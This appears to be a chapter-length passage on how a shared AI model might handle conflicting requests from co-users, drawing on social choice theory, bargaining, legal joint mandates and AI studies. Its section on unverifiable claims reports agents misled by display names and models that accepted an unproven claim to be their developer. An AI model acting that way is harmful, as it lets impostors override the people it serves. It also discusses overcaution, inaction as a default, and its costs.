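May's theorem assumes anonymity, which unequal weights violate. It therefore shows what follows if Ana and Ben should have equal votes, but it can't show that they should. It also can't settle the original thermostat dispute between the two housemates, because majority rule produces a tie when two people disagree.

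Vetoes violate neutrality because they favour leaving things as they are. That may be justified, as it is when a jury presumes a defendant innocent. The same reasoning supports keeping the family's recordings private unless everyone agrees to share them.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers might have reasons to relax anonymity, for instance when some people giving feedback have more experience. It cites work by the economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush on votes about questions that have a correct answer. If a person is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the best weight for that person's vote is log(p / (1 − p)).

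Suppose an engineer correctly identifies the cause of a software fault 90% of the time, and two colleagues each do so 60% of the time. With equal votes, the majority is right 79% of the time. With Nitzan and Paroush's weights, the engineer outvotes the other two together, and the group is right 90% of the time. This is a good argument for weighting expertise when the team is diagnosing the fault. It doesn't apply to a choice between 18°C and 22°C, because Ben isn't mistaken about which he prefers.

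With three or more options, majority votes can go round in a circle. Suppose the five friends planning a trip have these rankings:

| Friends | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Coast | Mountains | City |
| Two | Mountains | City | Coast |
| One (paying the deposit) | City | Coast | Mountains |

In pairwise votes among five friends, the coast beats the mountains by three to two, the mountains beat the city by four to one, and the city beats the coast by three to two. Giving the fifth friend three votes because he paid the deposit wouldn't end this cycle, while giving him five would let him decide every comparison alone.

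In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that the problem goes far beyond majority voting. He showed that no rule for turning people's rankings of at least three options into one group ranking can meet all of his conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out these conditions. The rule must handle any set of rankings, never produce a cycle, and respect any preference that everyone shares. How the group ranks two options must depend only on how people rank those two. There must also be no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows.

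Giving Ana precedence over all three temperatures meets every condition except the last. Arrow's theorem shows that a group that uses only rankings and wants to avoid a dictator must give up at least one other condition. This isn't an argument for precedence, and it doesn't rule out unequal weights. Groups that give up different conditions may get different results. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known voting rules each put a different option first.

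The thermostat family can avoid the cycle because temperatures lie on a line. If each person has an ideal temperature and likes other temperatures less the further they are from it, the middle ideal temperature wins or ties every majority vote. The ideals here are 18, 22 and 22, so the middle one is 22°C.

The weighted sum avoids Arrow's theorem in another way, by using how strongly people feel. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) points out that the possible group rankings depend on what information is available for comparing people's welfare, as well as on the conditions the rankings must meet.

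In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave the main argument for a weighted sum. He assumed that each person, and the group as a whole, chooses consistently between gambles, as in the definition of Ana's 6. He also assumed that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. He proved from these assumptions that the group's ratings must be a weighted sum of the members' ratings, plus a constant.

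Harsanyi's proof does not determine the weights. If the group must also prefer any change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off, every weight must be positive, so Ben and Cleo must each count for something. But Ana's weight could still be 1 or 1,000. Equal weights require both an assumption that people count equally and a way to compare their scales.

### Personal domains

With a weighted sum, Ana's strong preference for keeping Ben's bedroom cool could outweigh his weak preference for warming it. An operator can prevent this by giving each person a scope of authority, such as their own bedroom, and removing from *F* any action that overrides someone within their scope. The weights would then apply only to shared rooms.

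In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen proved that even a small amount of personal authority can conflict with a unanimous preference. Suppose the assistant can warm Ana's bedroom, Ben's bedroom or neither. Ana thinks warm bedrooms make people lazy, and she worries most about Ben, who has exams, so she would prefer to warm neither, then hers, then his. Ben thinks warmth is good for people, especially Ana, so he would prefer to warm hers, then his, then neither.

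If Ana decides about her own room, warming neither room ranks above warming hers. If Ben decides about his, warming his ranks above warming neither. Together, these rankings put warming Ben's room above warming Ana's, but both of them would rather warm Ana's room than Ben's.

Ana and Ben conflict because each cares about what happens in the other's room. The assistant should probably warm Ben's room and leave Ana's cool, since each wants that for their own room. They could still agree that she will accept a warm room if he accepts a cool one. The deal might not last, because Ana would be tempted to turn her heating off once his was off. The assistant could carry out a deal they had both agreed to, but it should not impose one just because it infers that both would prefer the result.

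### How bargaining power gets back in

The Nash product in the table treats a rating of zero as everyone's starting point. In Nash's original theory, each person starts from what they would get if they reached no agreement. Among the options that leave nobody worse off than that, the rule chooses the one that maximises

(U₁(a) − d₁) × (U₂(a) − d₂) × … × (U_N(a) − d_N),

where dᵢ is person *i*'s baseline, the value to them of having no agreement.

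If Ana could take down the thermostat and heat her own room, and valued that at 7, she would reject 20°C, which she rates at 6. Only 18°C would be left, even though Ben and Cleo gain nothing from it. If Ana's baseline were still zero but Ben could move to a warmer flat worth 8 to him, only 22°C would be left. The formula gives nobody an explicit weight, but it favours people who have good alternatives to an agreement.

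Nash bargaining can also penalise someone for needing an agreement. Suppose Ben is away and only Ana and Cleo must agree. With zero baselines, the products of their gains at 18, 20 and 22°C are 0, 36 and 0, so they choose 20°C. Now suppose that without an agreement the heating stays off, which is worth −10 to Cleo and 0 to Ana. The products become 10 × 10 = 100, 6 × 16 = 96 and 0 × 20 = 0. They now choose 18°C, Cleo's least preferred of the three, because having no agreement would be so bad for her.

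This may realistically predict how they would bargain, but it is a poor way to decide what is fair. An operator could instead set each person's baseline to what that person is entitled to. If Cleo is entitled to a rating of at least 5 and the other baselines are zero, the three-person calculation again gives 20°C.

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers a couple who buy a household robot together and argues that people will share a machine only if they find cooperation attractive enough. This is a reason not to ignore people's alternatives entirely. If Ana can do better by taking down the thermostat, a rule that gives her less may leave the others with no assistant. But Critch also warns that people may exaggerate their alternatives to get a better deal, as Ben could by inventing the warmer flat.

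### Reporting a false preference

Suppose the operator uses the weighted sum and gives Ana a weight of 1.5. With honest ratings, 20°C has a total of 22, 22°C has 20 and the third option has 15, so the assistant chooses 20°C. If Ben rates 20°C at 4 instead of his true 7, its total falls to 19 and the assistant chooses 22°C. Ben then gets the option he really rates at 10, while Ana gets an option she rates at 0 instead of one she rates at 6. Ben could have changed the result with any rating below 5 for 20°C.

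Lying can also backfire. If Ana tries to get 18°C by reporting that 20°C is worth 0 to her, and the others are honest, the totals are 15, 13 and 20, so she gets 22°C, her least favourite option. To lie successfully, people often need to know what others have reported, which is easy in a group chat where everyone can read earlier messages. Conitzer and colleagues note that people may have less incentive to lie if they don't know each other's preferences, but warn that designers often can't guarantee that they won't know. Someone might also join the chat under a second name to get a second vote.

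The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if people can have any ranking of the options, every voting rule with at least three possible outcomes either has a dictator or sometimes rewards a dishonest vote. Gibbard's version also covers rules in which people submit numbers or take other actions.

If Ana has precedence, no one gains by lying, because she gets what she asks for and Ben and Cleo can't change the outcome. That is hardly a reason to adopt the rule, since it removes Ben and Cleo's motive to lie only by making their reports useless. The theorem also doesn't show how often people will find a profitable lie, or whether a family that gets on well will look for one.

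A better response is to use what the operator knows about people's preferences. In the example of the two housemates, the assistant averaged the temperatures they asked for. With equal weights, the one who wants 18°C could get it by asking for 14°C, because her housemate asked for 22°C. Conitzer and colleagues describe the same trick with ratings. Someone who thinks an answer deserves a 3 can report 0 to pull the average towards 3, but this doesn't move the median, or middle, rating when two other people have given it a 6.

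Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each report an ideal temperature, and the assistant chooses the median, 22°C. Ana's ideal is 18°C, but she gains nothing by asking for 10°C because the median would still be 22°C. No one can gain by misreporting their ideal if each person likes a temperature less the further it is from that ideal.

Unequal weights don't necessarily reward lying either. *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (2026) studies rules for combining people's proposals for dividing a budget. It extends a family of median-based rules to voters with unequal weights and proves that nobody can gain by misreporting. But a weighted median can miss a compromise. If Ben and Cleo have one vote each, it gives 22°C when Ana has fewer than two votes and 18°C when she has more. It never gives 20°C, although that is the only option that nobody rates at 0.

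### Letting people live with their choices

In an "assistance game", a machine helps a person without knowing in advance what that person wants. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to a machine that helps several people. In one version, the machine first watches the people act for themselves, then tries to maximise the sum of their benefits.

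People who know that the machine is learning from them have a reason to mislead it. Fickinger and colleagues apply Gibbard's theorem to show that, when the demonstrations matter little in themselves, any deterministic rule that always gives each person a best strategy, whatever the others do, must either let one person dictate the outcome or allow only two outcomes. In a small simulated grid, they calculate a misleading route that one person could take to steer the machine towards her own goals.

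Their remedy is shared control. The machine lets each person operate the system for a while, so anyone who pretends to want something has to live with the result. In the flat, Ben might control the thermostat for several nights before the assistant takes over, so he could no longer influence the assistant merely by typing a false preference.

A follow-up paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), works out how much the demonstrations must matter to people for honesty to be their best choice. Let β measure how much a person cares about the direct results of their own choices compared with what the machine does later. Honesty is always best if β is greater than M/γ, where M is the highest possible rating and γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best and second-best options. In the flat, M is 10 and γ is Ben's gap of 3, so honesty is sure to be best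 if β exceeds 10/3. If Ben controls four nights for every night the assistant controls, he would lose 4 × 3 = 12 points by choosing 20°C to mislead it, and could gain at most 10.

A smaller stake can also reduce the incentive to vote dishonestly. Fickinger and colleagues analysed a vote among three people with three options and ties broken at random. When votes had no direct consequences, people had a reason to vote dishonestly in a third of the possible cases. This fell to a ninth when they cared equally about the direct consequences and the final result.

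An assistant that only sees people choose their favourite temperature still can't learn how they feel about the others. If Ben sets 22°C every night, the assistant never learns that he finds 20°C almost as good. Fickinger and colleagues propose that the assistant carry out a person's choice only if that person hasn't chosen it before, which reveals a ranking over several turns. The assistant also occasionally takes a random action. The researchers prove that with *M* options, the ratio of the best possible total benefit to the benefit this method achieves grows no faster than √(M log M).

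Shared control suits low-stakes choices that people can repeat. It is a bad way to find out whether the engineer really wants to publish the software, because he would show that preference by publishing it. Ana could also harm Cleo by setting the flat to 18°C on the nights she controls it, so the protective limit would have to apply during the trial. Fickinger and colleagues assume that everyone's ratings add up to the same total, which is another decision about how to compare people.

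### Weights that shift with the evidence

People who report honestly may still disagree about facts, and Critch proved that fixed weights can then be inefficient. If two people know that they hold different beliefs, a machine may have to change the weight it gives each of them over time so that no other plan would look better to both at the start.

After the machine has made a set of observations *o*, person *i*'s weight becomes proportional to

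wᵢ × Pᵢ(o),

where wᵢ is their starting weight and Pᵢ(o) is the probability that person *i* gave to those observations, given what the machine had done. People who predict better gain weight. The machine also uses each person's own beliefs to estimate how well an action will serve that person.

Suppose Cleo is away, and Ana and Ben must agree on a heating plan for February. Ana is 80% sure January will be mild, while Ben is 80% sure it will be cold. With fixed equal weights, the totals for 18, 20 and 22°C are 10, 13 and 10, so they get 20°C, which Ana values at 6 and Ben at 7.

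Under Critch's rule, a mild January changes their weights to 4 to 1 in Ana's favour. The totals become 40, 31 and 10, and the assistant chooses 18°C. A cold January reverses the weights and leads to 22°C. Before January, each is 80% sure of getting an outcome they rate at 10, so each expects a value of 8 and therefore prefers the shifting weights.

In effect, they have made a bet on the weather, with control of the thermostat as the stake. In Critch's own example, two people have a robot that must divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20, but can expect 27 from an agreement that gives the whole cake to whoever better predicts what colour the robot's sensors will show.

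Their agreement depends on contradictory forecasts, so one of them will spend February at a temperature they rate at 0. Shifting weights may also favour someone who already has an advantage. If Ana alone could see years of heating records, she might predict better and so gain control. Critch assumes that both people know each other's beliefs and have nothing more to learn from each other, but he acknowledges that this is unrealistic when one has seen evidence that the other hasn't.

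If Ana and Ben had the same beliefs, their weights would stay fixed and Critch's rule would reduce to Harsanyi's weighted sum. Critch's rule doesn't determine the starting weights, and Critch points out that a plan that serves one person and ignores the other can also be efficient in his sense. For a family, it is probably better to forecast the weather from the best available evidence and keep the weights fixed, since few people who share a thermostat intend to bet control of it on whose forecasts are right.

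### Rules hidden in training

A model may already have learned from a process that combines people's preferences in a way nobody deliberately chose. Developers who train a reward model on comparisons from many people usually treat disagreement as noise around a single correct score. Halpern and colleagues explain that this method ranks responses as the Borda count does if there is unlimited data, each response has a separate score, and all responses are equally likely to appear in the comparisons.

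In a Borda count with three options, each person's first choice gets two points, their second gets one and their last gets none. Suppose three people rank 18, 20 and 22°C, and the totals are 2, 3 and 4 points, so 22°C wins. The result can depend on who writes the list. If the assistant lists 20°C three times, with slightly different lighting, and all three people rank these versions in the same order, there are now five options, and each person's choices get 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. The top-ranked version of 20°C gets nine points and beats 22°C, which gets eight.

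Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicates are common among a language model's possible answers. They also describe a more basic failure, which is that a real reward model cannot score every response independently and, under some conditions, can rank a response below one that everyone likes less.

They discuss an alternative called a maximal lottery, which works directly with majority comparisons. It picks an option at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery beats it on average. For the five friends' trip, it would give the coast a 60% chance and the mountains and the city 20% each. If one option beats every other, as 22°C does in the flat, it always picks that option. Under a standard model of noisy choices, its worst-case loss of total benefit is about as low as any rule can achieve using only anonymous pairwise comparisons.

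Changing how developers train models would not give Ana, Ben and Cleo the right weights, because they were probably not among the people who gave the feedback. One of Conitzer and colleagues' proposals would suit a shared assistant better. In it, a model predicts how each person would rate each response, and an explicit rule combines the predictions. In the flat, a language model could estimate the three people's ratings from their messages, and ordinary software could apply the protective limit and the weights. The estimates might be wrong, but Ben could check whether he lost because of Ana's weight or because the model had misjudged how much he liked 20°C.

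## What to do when no one clearly has the final say

Before an assistant can give Ana's request extra weight, it needs to establish that Ana made the request and that she has some right to decide about the heating. These often require different evidence, and a message that reads "I'm the boss" isn't proof of either. If she logs in with her own password, that is good evidence of who she is, but it doesn't show whether she still owns the flat. A login shared by the whole family shows only that someone who knows the password is there. At work, a staff directory can link an account to the release manager, although it may be out of date if she has just changed jobs.

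The assistant doesn't need proof of authority for every request. If someone in the living room asks for quieter music, their being there is reason enough to listen to them. But an operator could require a personal login to unlock the front door, and confirmation from the account holder's phone to cancel the service.

### Telling voices apart

*MP-Bench* (Shih, Kuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 voice agents on conversations among three speakers with computer-generated voices. Ten of the agents reply in real time, as a smart speaker must, and none of them correctly answered more than 33% of the questions about what each speaker had said. When the answer was one of the three speakers' names, nine of the ten did worse than random guessing, partly because some gave only generic replies.

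Gemini-3.1-Pro, which processes the whole recording before it answers, scored 73%. When the researchers gave it perfect transcripts instead, it scored 87% with speaker labels and 5% without them, though they had deliberately removed questions that a model could answer without labels. An operator can't easily fix the problem with a better prompt. Telling five of the real-time agents that several people might be speaking raised their scores by about three points at most.

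The recordings had distinct voices, no background noise and no overlapping speech, so a family kitchen would probably be harder. But the agents had to work out the speakers' names from the conversation, while a smart speaker can compare a voice with a profile the person recorded in advance.

*HEAR Who Said What* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real recordings of meetings, broadcasts and everyday conversations. Gemini-3.1-Pro averaged 88.8% on the multiple-choice questions and GPT-4o-audio 48.5%, while several smaller open models scored below 25%. The researchers also replaced one remark with the same words in another participant's voice, which changed the correct answer. They found that models often guessed the speaker from the words rather than the voice. Such a model might attribute the grandson's complaint about the gas bill to his mother, because she usually complains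 about bills, and infer that she wants the heating down.

### Claims nobody can check

Names in a written chat can mislead an assistant too. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that checked a person's account ID in one channel but relied on the display name in a new one. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), Abbas and Xu found that five models all rejected a bare claim to be their developer, but three later accepted it without outside proof. The application should therefore establish who someone is, as Claude Code did in Slack by relying on personal accounts.

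Sometimes the assistant has to respond to a claim that the application can't check. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be more careful about unverified instructions that would loosen its behaviour than about those that would restrict it. In their example, the operator has allowed swearing, but a user's message contains a line, supposedly from the operator, that forbids it. Claude can stop swearing, because it would do that even if the user asked. If the line instead permitted something the operator hadn't allowed, Claude should normally trust it no more than it trusts the user.

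This works because everyone who might have written the line is entitled to ask for cleaner language, so it doesn't matter who did. But among co-users, a request for restraint can take something away from another person. Suppose someone tells the family's assistant, "I've spoken to the doctor, so stop reminding Grandma to take her heart tablets." The assistant would be doing less, but if the claim is false, the grandmother could end up in hospital. Someone might similarly ask it not to tell a housemate that the door is unlocked, or to stop answering a teenager's questions about contraception.

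The assistant could instead consider who might be harmed by the restraint. It can agree not to swear at someone who asks without checking anything, but a request that would withdraw help from another person deserves the same caution as a request to unlock something. Continuing the tablets could also be unsafe, because the doctor may really have stopped them. The assistant should tell the grandmother what it has heard and suggest that she check with the doctor or a pharmacist before the next dose.

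### How people share a mandate

Even when the assistant knows who is speaking, it may have two principals with equal standing. Banks, families and businesses have long dealt with this, usually by agreeing in advance which decisions one person can make alone.

| Arrangement | What one person can do | What needs wider agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Joint bank account, either may sign | Make any payment | Nothing, unless the holders change the mandate |
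| Joint bank account, both must sign | Pay money in | Every payment out |
| Parents who share responsibility for a child in England | Make everyday decisions about the child's care | A few grave steps, such as sterilisation or circumcision |
| Business partners in the United Kingdom | Make ordinary contracts for the firm | A majority settles disputes about ordinary business, and everyone must agree to change the kind of business |
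| Trustees of a private trust in England | Very little | Almost every decision, unless the trust's terms allow otherwise |

The parents' arrangement comes from the Children Act 1989, which lets each parent act without the other, and from a 1999 Court of Appeal judgment that singled out a small group of more serious decisions. Parents who can't agree on one of these can ask a court to decide. The partners' arrangement is the default under the Partnership Act 1890, but partners can change it by contract.

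Agency law also allows several people to appoint the same agent for one matter, as co-principals. The American Law Institute's 1958 *Restatement* presumed that such an agent could act only for them jointly unless they had agreed otherwise. If two friends hired an agent to sell their boat, the agent couldn't use that authority to make a private deal for one of them.

In several of these arrangements, one person can take routine actions alone, but serious or irreversible ones need everyone's agreement. A shared assistant could follow the same pattern. Either housemate could ask it to move the thermostat by a degree or two, but both would have to agree before it deleted the door camera's recordings or gave a stranger the entry code. In the software team, where the manager already has authority over release dates, the pattern would apply only to decisions that haven't been assigned to anyone.

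The pattern has exceptions. In an emergency, one person should be able to do something drastic, such as shutting off the gas. Most US states have adopted a version of the Uniform Trust Code, which lets the remaining trustees act without an unavailable trustee when the trust's property needs quick protection. It also lets trustees decide by majority when they can't all agree, so that one person can't block a decision.

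Routine acts can add up. If either holder of a joint account can sign alone, one of them can empty it in a single payment or in fifty small ones. An assistant should therefore consider the total effect of one person's requests, not only each request separately. When account holders are in a dispute, banks often require both signatures or freeze the account. That stops either holder from taking all the money, but it can leave someone unable to pay the rent.

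### What the assistant can try first

An assistant can often avoid choosing between people by giving each of them a separate result. Askell and colleagues suggest something similar for a case where an operator requires formal English and a user writes in French. If Claude can't tell whether the operator meant to exclude other languages, it might reply formally in both English and French. Similarly, Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's October 2026 revision as telling the model to cover all its bases, if it can, when a question is ambiguous. The friends could get one itinerary for the coast and another for the mountains, and two housemates with separate radiators could each have their bedroom at the temperature they want.

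The team has only one product to release, so this won't help them. But while the date is still undecided, the assistant can do the work nobody disputes, which is to test the repair, write the release notes and prepare everything for publication. It should avoid preparations that would settle the argument by themselves. If the friends agreed that they needed transport but were still choosing between the coast and the mountains, buying them non-refundable train tickets to the coast would effectively make the choice for them.

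Next, the assistant should state the conflict, which the models that Laddha and colleagues tested almost never did. It could send a short message saying that one housemate wants 18°C and the other wants 22°C, and that the flat is at 20°C now and will stay there until ten unless they choose something else. Both housemates would then know that they disagree and what will happen if they do nothing. Sometimes this is enough, because one of them didn't know that the other was cold.

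If the users still disagree, the assistant can ask a question, wait, or refer the matter to somebody with authority. At work, that person may be the manager's boss. Housemates may have nobody above them, so the assistant could suggest a procedure, such as taking turns or tossing a coin. A coin toss is a reasonable way to choose a film, but a poor way to decide whether someone with asthma has to sleep in a cold room.

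### When a question is worth the interruption

An assistant that asks about everything will soon annoy people into clicking "yes" without reading. Askell and colleagues want Claude to ask when something is genuinely ambiguous, but they consider it a fault to check in more than necessary on simple tasks.

Suppose the assistant thinks it knows what the co-users would accept, but has a 20% chance of being wrong, and interrupting them costs 1. If a mistake would cost 2, acting without asking has an expected cost of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so it should act. If a mistake would cost 50, the expected cost is 0.2 × 50 = 10, so it should ask. More generally, with a chance of error *p*, a mistake that costs *L* and an interruption that costs *c*, it should ask when

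p × L > c.

When the assistant has a 20% chance of being wrong, it should ask if a mistake would be more than 5 times as bad as asking. If a mistake would be 50 times as bad, it should ask unless it is at least 98% sure.

This assumes that asking one person one question settles the matter. If the assistant has to interrupt all five friends, at a loss of 1 each, asking is worthwhile only if a mistake would cause a loss of more than 25. The answer may also be wrong. If a 5% chance of error remained after someone replied, asking about the mistake with a loss of 50 would have a total expected loss of 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5, still far below the 10 expected without asking.

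An assistant has more reason to ask when the same decision recurs. The mistake with a loss of 2 isn't worth a question tonight, but if the same doubt arises every night, three nights of guessing have an expected loss of 1.2. One question that settles the rule for the whole winter has a loss of only 1. The assistant should therefore ask "What should I do on weeknights?" rather than "What should I do tonight?"

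The assistant can also make mistakes less harmful. If it books the friends a hotel room with free cancellation, a wrong guess might do 2 units of harm instead of 50, so the assistant no longer needs to interrupt anyone.

The calculation has a weakness when several people are involved, because the burdens may fall on different people. A mistake would hurt the customers, but an assistant that has learned to avoid annoying the manager may give too much weight to interrupting her. Low expected harm also doesn't give anyone authority they lack. If both holders must sign for a payment, the absent one's signature is still required even if there is a 99% chance that she would agree.

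Asking also requires the assistant to notice what information it lacks. In Yang and colleagues' scheduling test, a model has to ask participants for any missing availability without inventing preferences for them. A home assistant might likewise invent a preference for the grandmother when she hasn't said anything about the temperature. Her silence could mean that she is content or that she is asleep.

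### Waiting takes a side

An assistant that does nothing until people agree can favor one of them, because two co-users may want different states of the world and one of those states may already exist. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec uses a version of this approach for conflicts between two root-level principles, where a model should default to inaction. That makes sense for principles that are mostly prohibitions, since doing nothing usually violates neither of them.

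If the flat is at 18°C and the assistant waits for an agreement, the housemate who wants 18°C gets what she asked for. In the release dispute, waiting until Monday is what the manager wants. Whoever prefers things as they are also has a reason not to answer the assistant's question, because they get their way until they reply.

Askell and colleagues warn that being unhelpful is "never trivially 'safe'" from Anthropic's point of view. They make an exception for genuine requests from Anthropic to pause Claude or stop its actions, partly because stopping rarely does harm. Co-users can't rely on that assumption, because although pausing a file deletion harms almost nobody, pausing the heating in January could harm the grandmother within hours.

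An assistant can reduce the advantage of moving first by restoring the last setting that everyone accepted. It can also choose a temporary compromise, such as 20°C, and make clear that this won't count as a precedent. Or it can set a deadline after which a rule that the co-users accepted earlier takes effect, such as voting or taking turns.

When no compromise is possible, as with whether to release software tonight, the assistant should consider which mistake people could undo. The team can usually release the software tomorrow instead, but it can't retrieve a version that customers have already installed. That is a reason to wait, unless the old version is deleting customers' records every hour, because the team may be unable to recover those either. In that case, the assistant should urgently contact someone who can decide.

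### Secrets between co-users

The assistant may be unable to state a conflict or ask a useful question without revealing what somebody told it. Suppose two housemates ask it to negotiate a new one-year lease for both of them. One then tells it privately that she plans to move out in March and asks it not to tell the other, who would be left paying the whole rent.

Lawyers face this problem when they represent two clients in the same matter. Under the American Bar Association's commentary on its conflict-of-interest rule, Rule 1.7, a lawyer should tell both clients at the outset that the lawyer will share relevant information with each of them and will have to withdraw if either wants to keep something important from the other. The clients can agree to exceptions. For example, two companies setting up a joint business might let their lawyer keep each one's trade secrets from the other.

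Authorities disagree about whether a lawyer who represents both spouses may tell one of them the other's secret when nobody settled this beforehand. In *A. v. B.* (1999), a New Jersey law firm had prepared wills for a married couple and then learned that the husband had a child with another woman. The state's supreme court allowed the firm to tell the wife that the child existed, because property she left to her husband might eventually pass to that child. In 1997, the Florida Bar considered a similar case, in which a husband had secretly provided for another woman in his will, and concluded that the lawyer had to keep the secret and stop representing both spouses.

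Florida's approach suits a shared assistant better. Joint clients hire a lawyer for one matter, but people may tell an assistant about their health, their debts and their fear of a partner. If the assistant passed on whatever it thought was relevant to someone else, a misjudgement could put a person in danger. It should keep the housemate's secret but stop working on the joint lease, and tell her that it won't continue unless she informs the other housemate or they change the plan. When he asks why the work has stopped, it can truthfully say that it can't help with this lease and suggest that the two of them talk before signing.

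He may guess that something is wrong, which would intrude on her privacy, but otherwise the assistant would help lead him into a year of rent he can't afford. A secret that doesn't affect a joint task, such as a surprise birthday party, doesn't need to be handled this way.

Software can prevent some leaks by storing private and shared information separately. *MuPPET* (2026), a privacy test for assistants in group chats, gives the model one memory about the one user it mainly supports and another for the group. An assistant that serves everyone equally would need a private memory for each person, and it would still have to recognise when one person's secret made a joint task unfair to another.

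### Who should write the rules

Most of these difficulties are easier to resolve if someone has already settled who decides what. The operator could do this, but a company that sells assistants to millions of homes doesn't know who sleeps in which bedroom. A local administrator knows more but may be a party to the dispute, like the housemate who installed the heating. Letting the whole group decide is fairer in principle, but the group would first have to agree on how to decide, and people who depend on one another may agree to things they would otherwise refuse.

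The operator should set the protective limits and the defaults that apply until the group chooses otherwise. The co-users should decide among themselves who makes the remaining decisions, and the administrator should enter the result without having any extra say over it. In a workplace, the company should decide who makes those decisions, since the authority comes from the company. It shouldn't leave this to whichever manager happened to install the software.

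Changing the allocation is a grave act in the sense of the joint mandates, so it should normally need everyone's agreement. But requiring unanimity protects whatever rule came first. If the housemate wrote her 18°C rule before the other moved in, she could veto every attempt to change it. So the requirement should cover only rules that all current co-users have accepted, and the rules should be open to change again when someone new moves in. People could also give their rules an expiry date, such as the end of the heating season.

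Co-users need to know the rules to object to them. When someone joins, the assistant should explain who decides what and who can change this. When a rule blocks a request, the assistant should name the rule, saying "The household's rule limits the flat to 21°C at night" instead of "I can't set 22°C." It should also keep a record of contested decisions about shared matters that everyone affected can read, with the requests, the rule it applied and what it did. The record should leave out private conversations, because an abusive partner could read it too.

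A challenge to a rule does little good if the person who wrote the rule decides it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation offers a model for some serious cases. Where the law allows a company to make a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, the person affected can often demand human review. A thermostat setting would rarely qualify, but a shift assignment might. The engineer could then take his complaint to someone other than the manager.

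A shared flat has no such reviewer, so the operator could instead let any adult co-user suspend a disputed rule about a shared room. The setting would then return to a neutral default until everyone accepted a new rule. Spending caps and protective limits would stay in force, so nobody could use a suspension to run up another person's bill or turn off the heat. The housemate who wants 18°C would then have a reason to answer the assistant's question, because the flat would no longer stay cold if she didn't reply.
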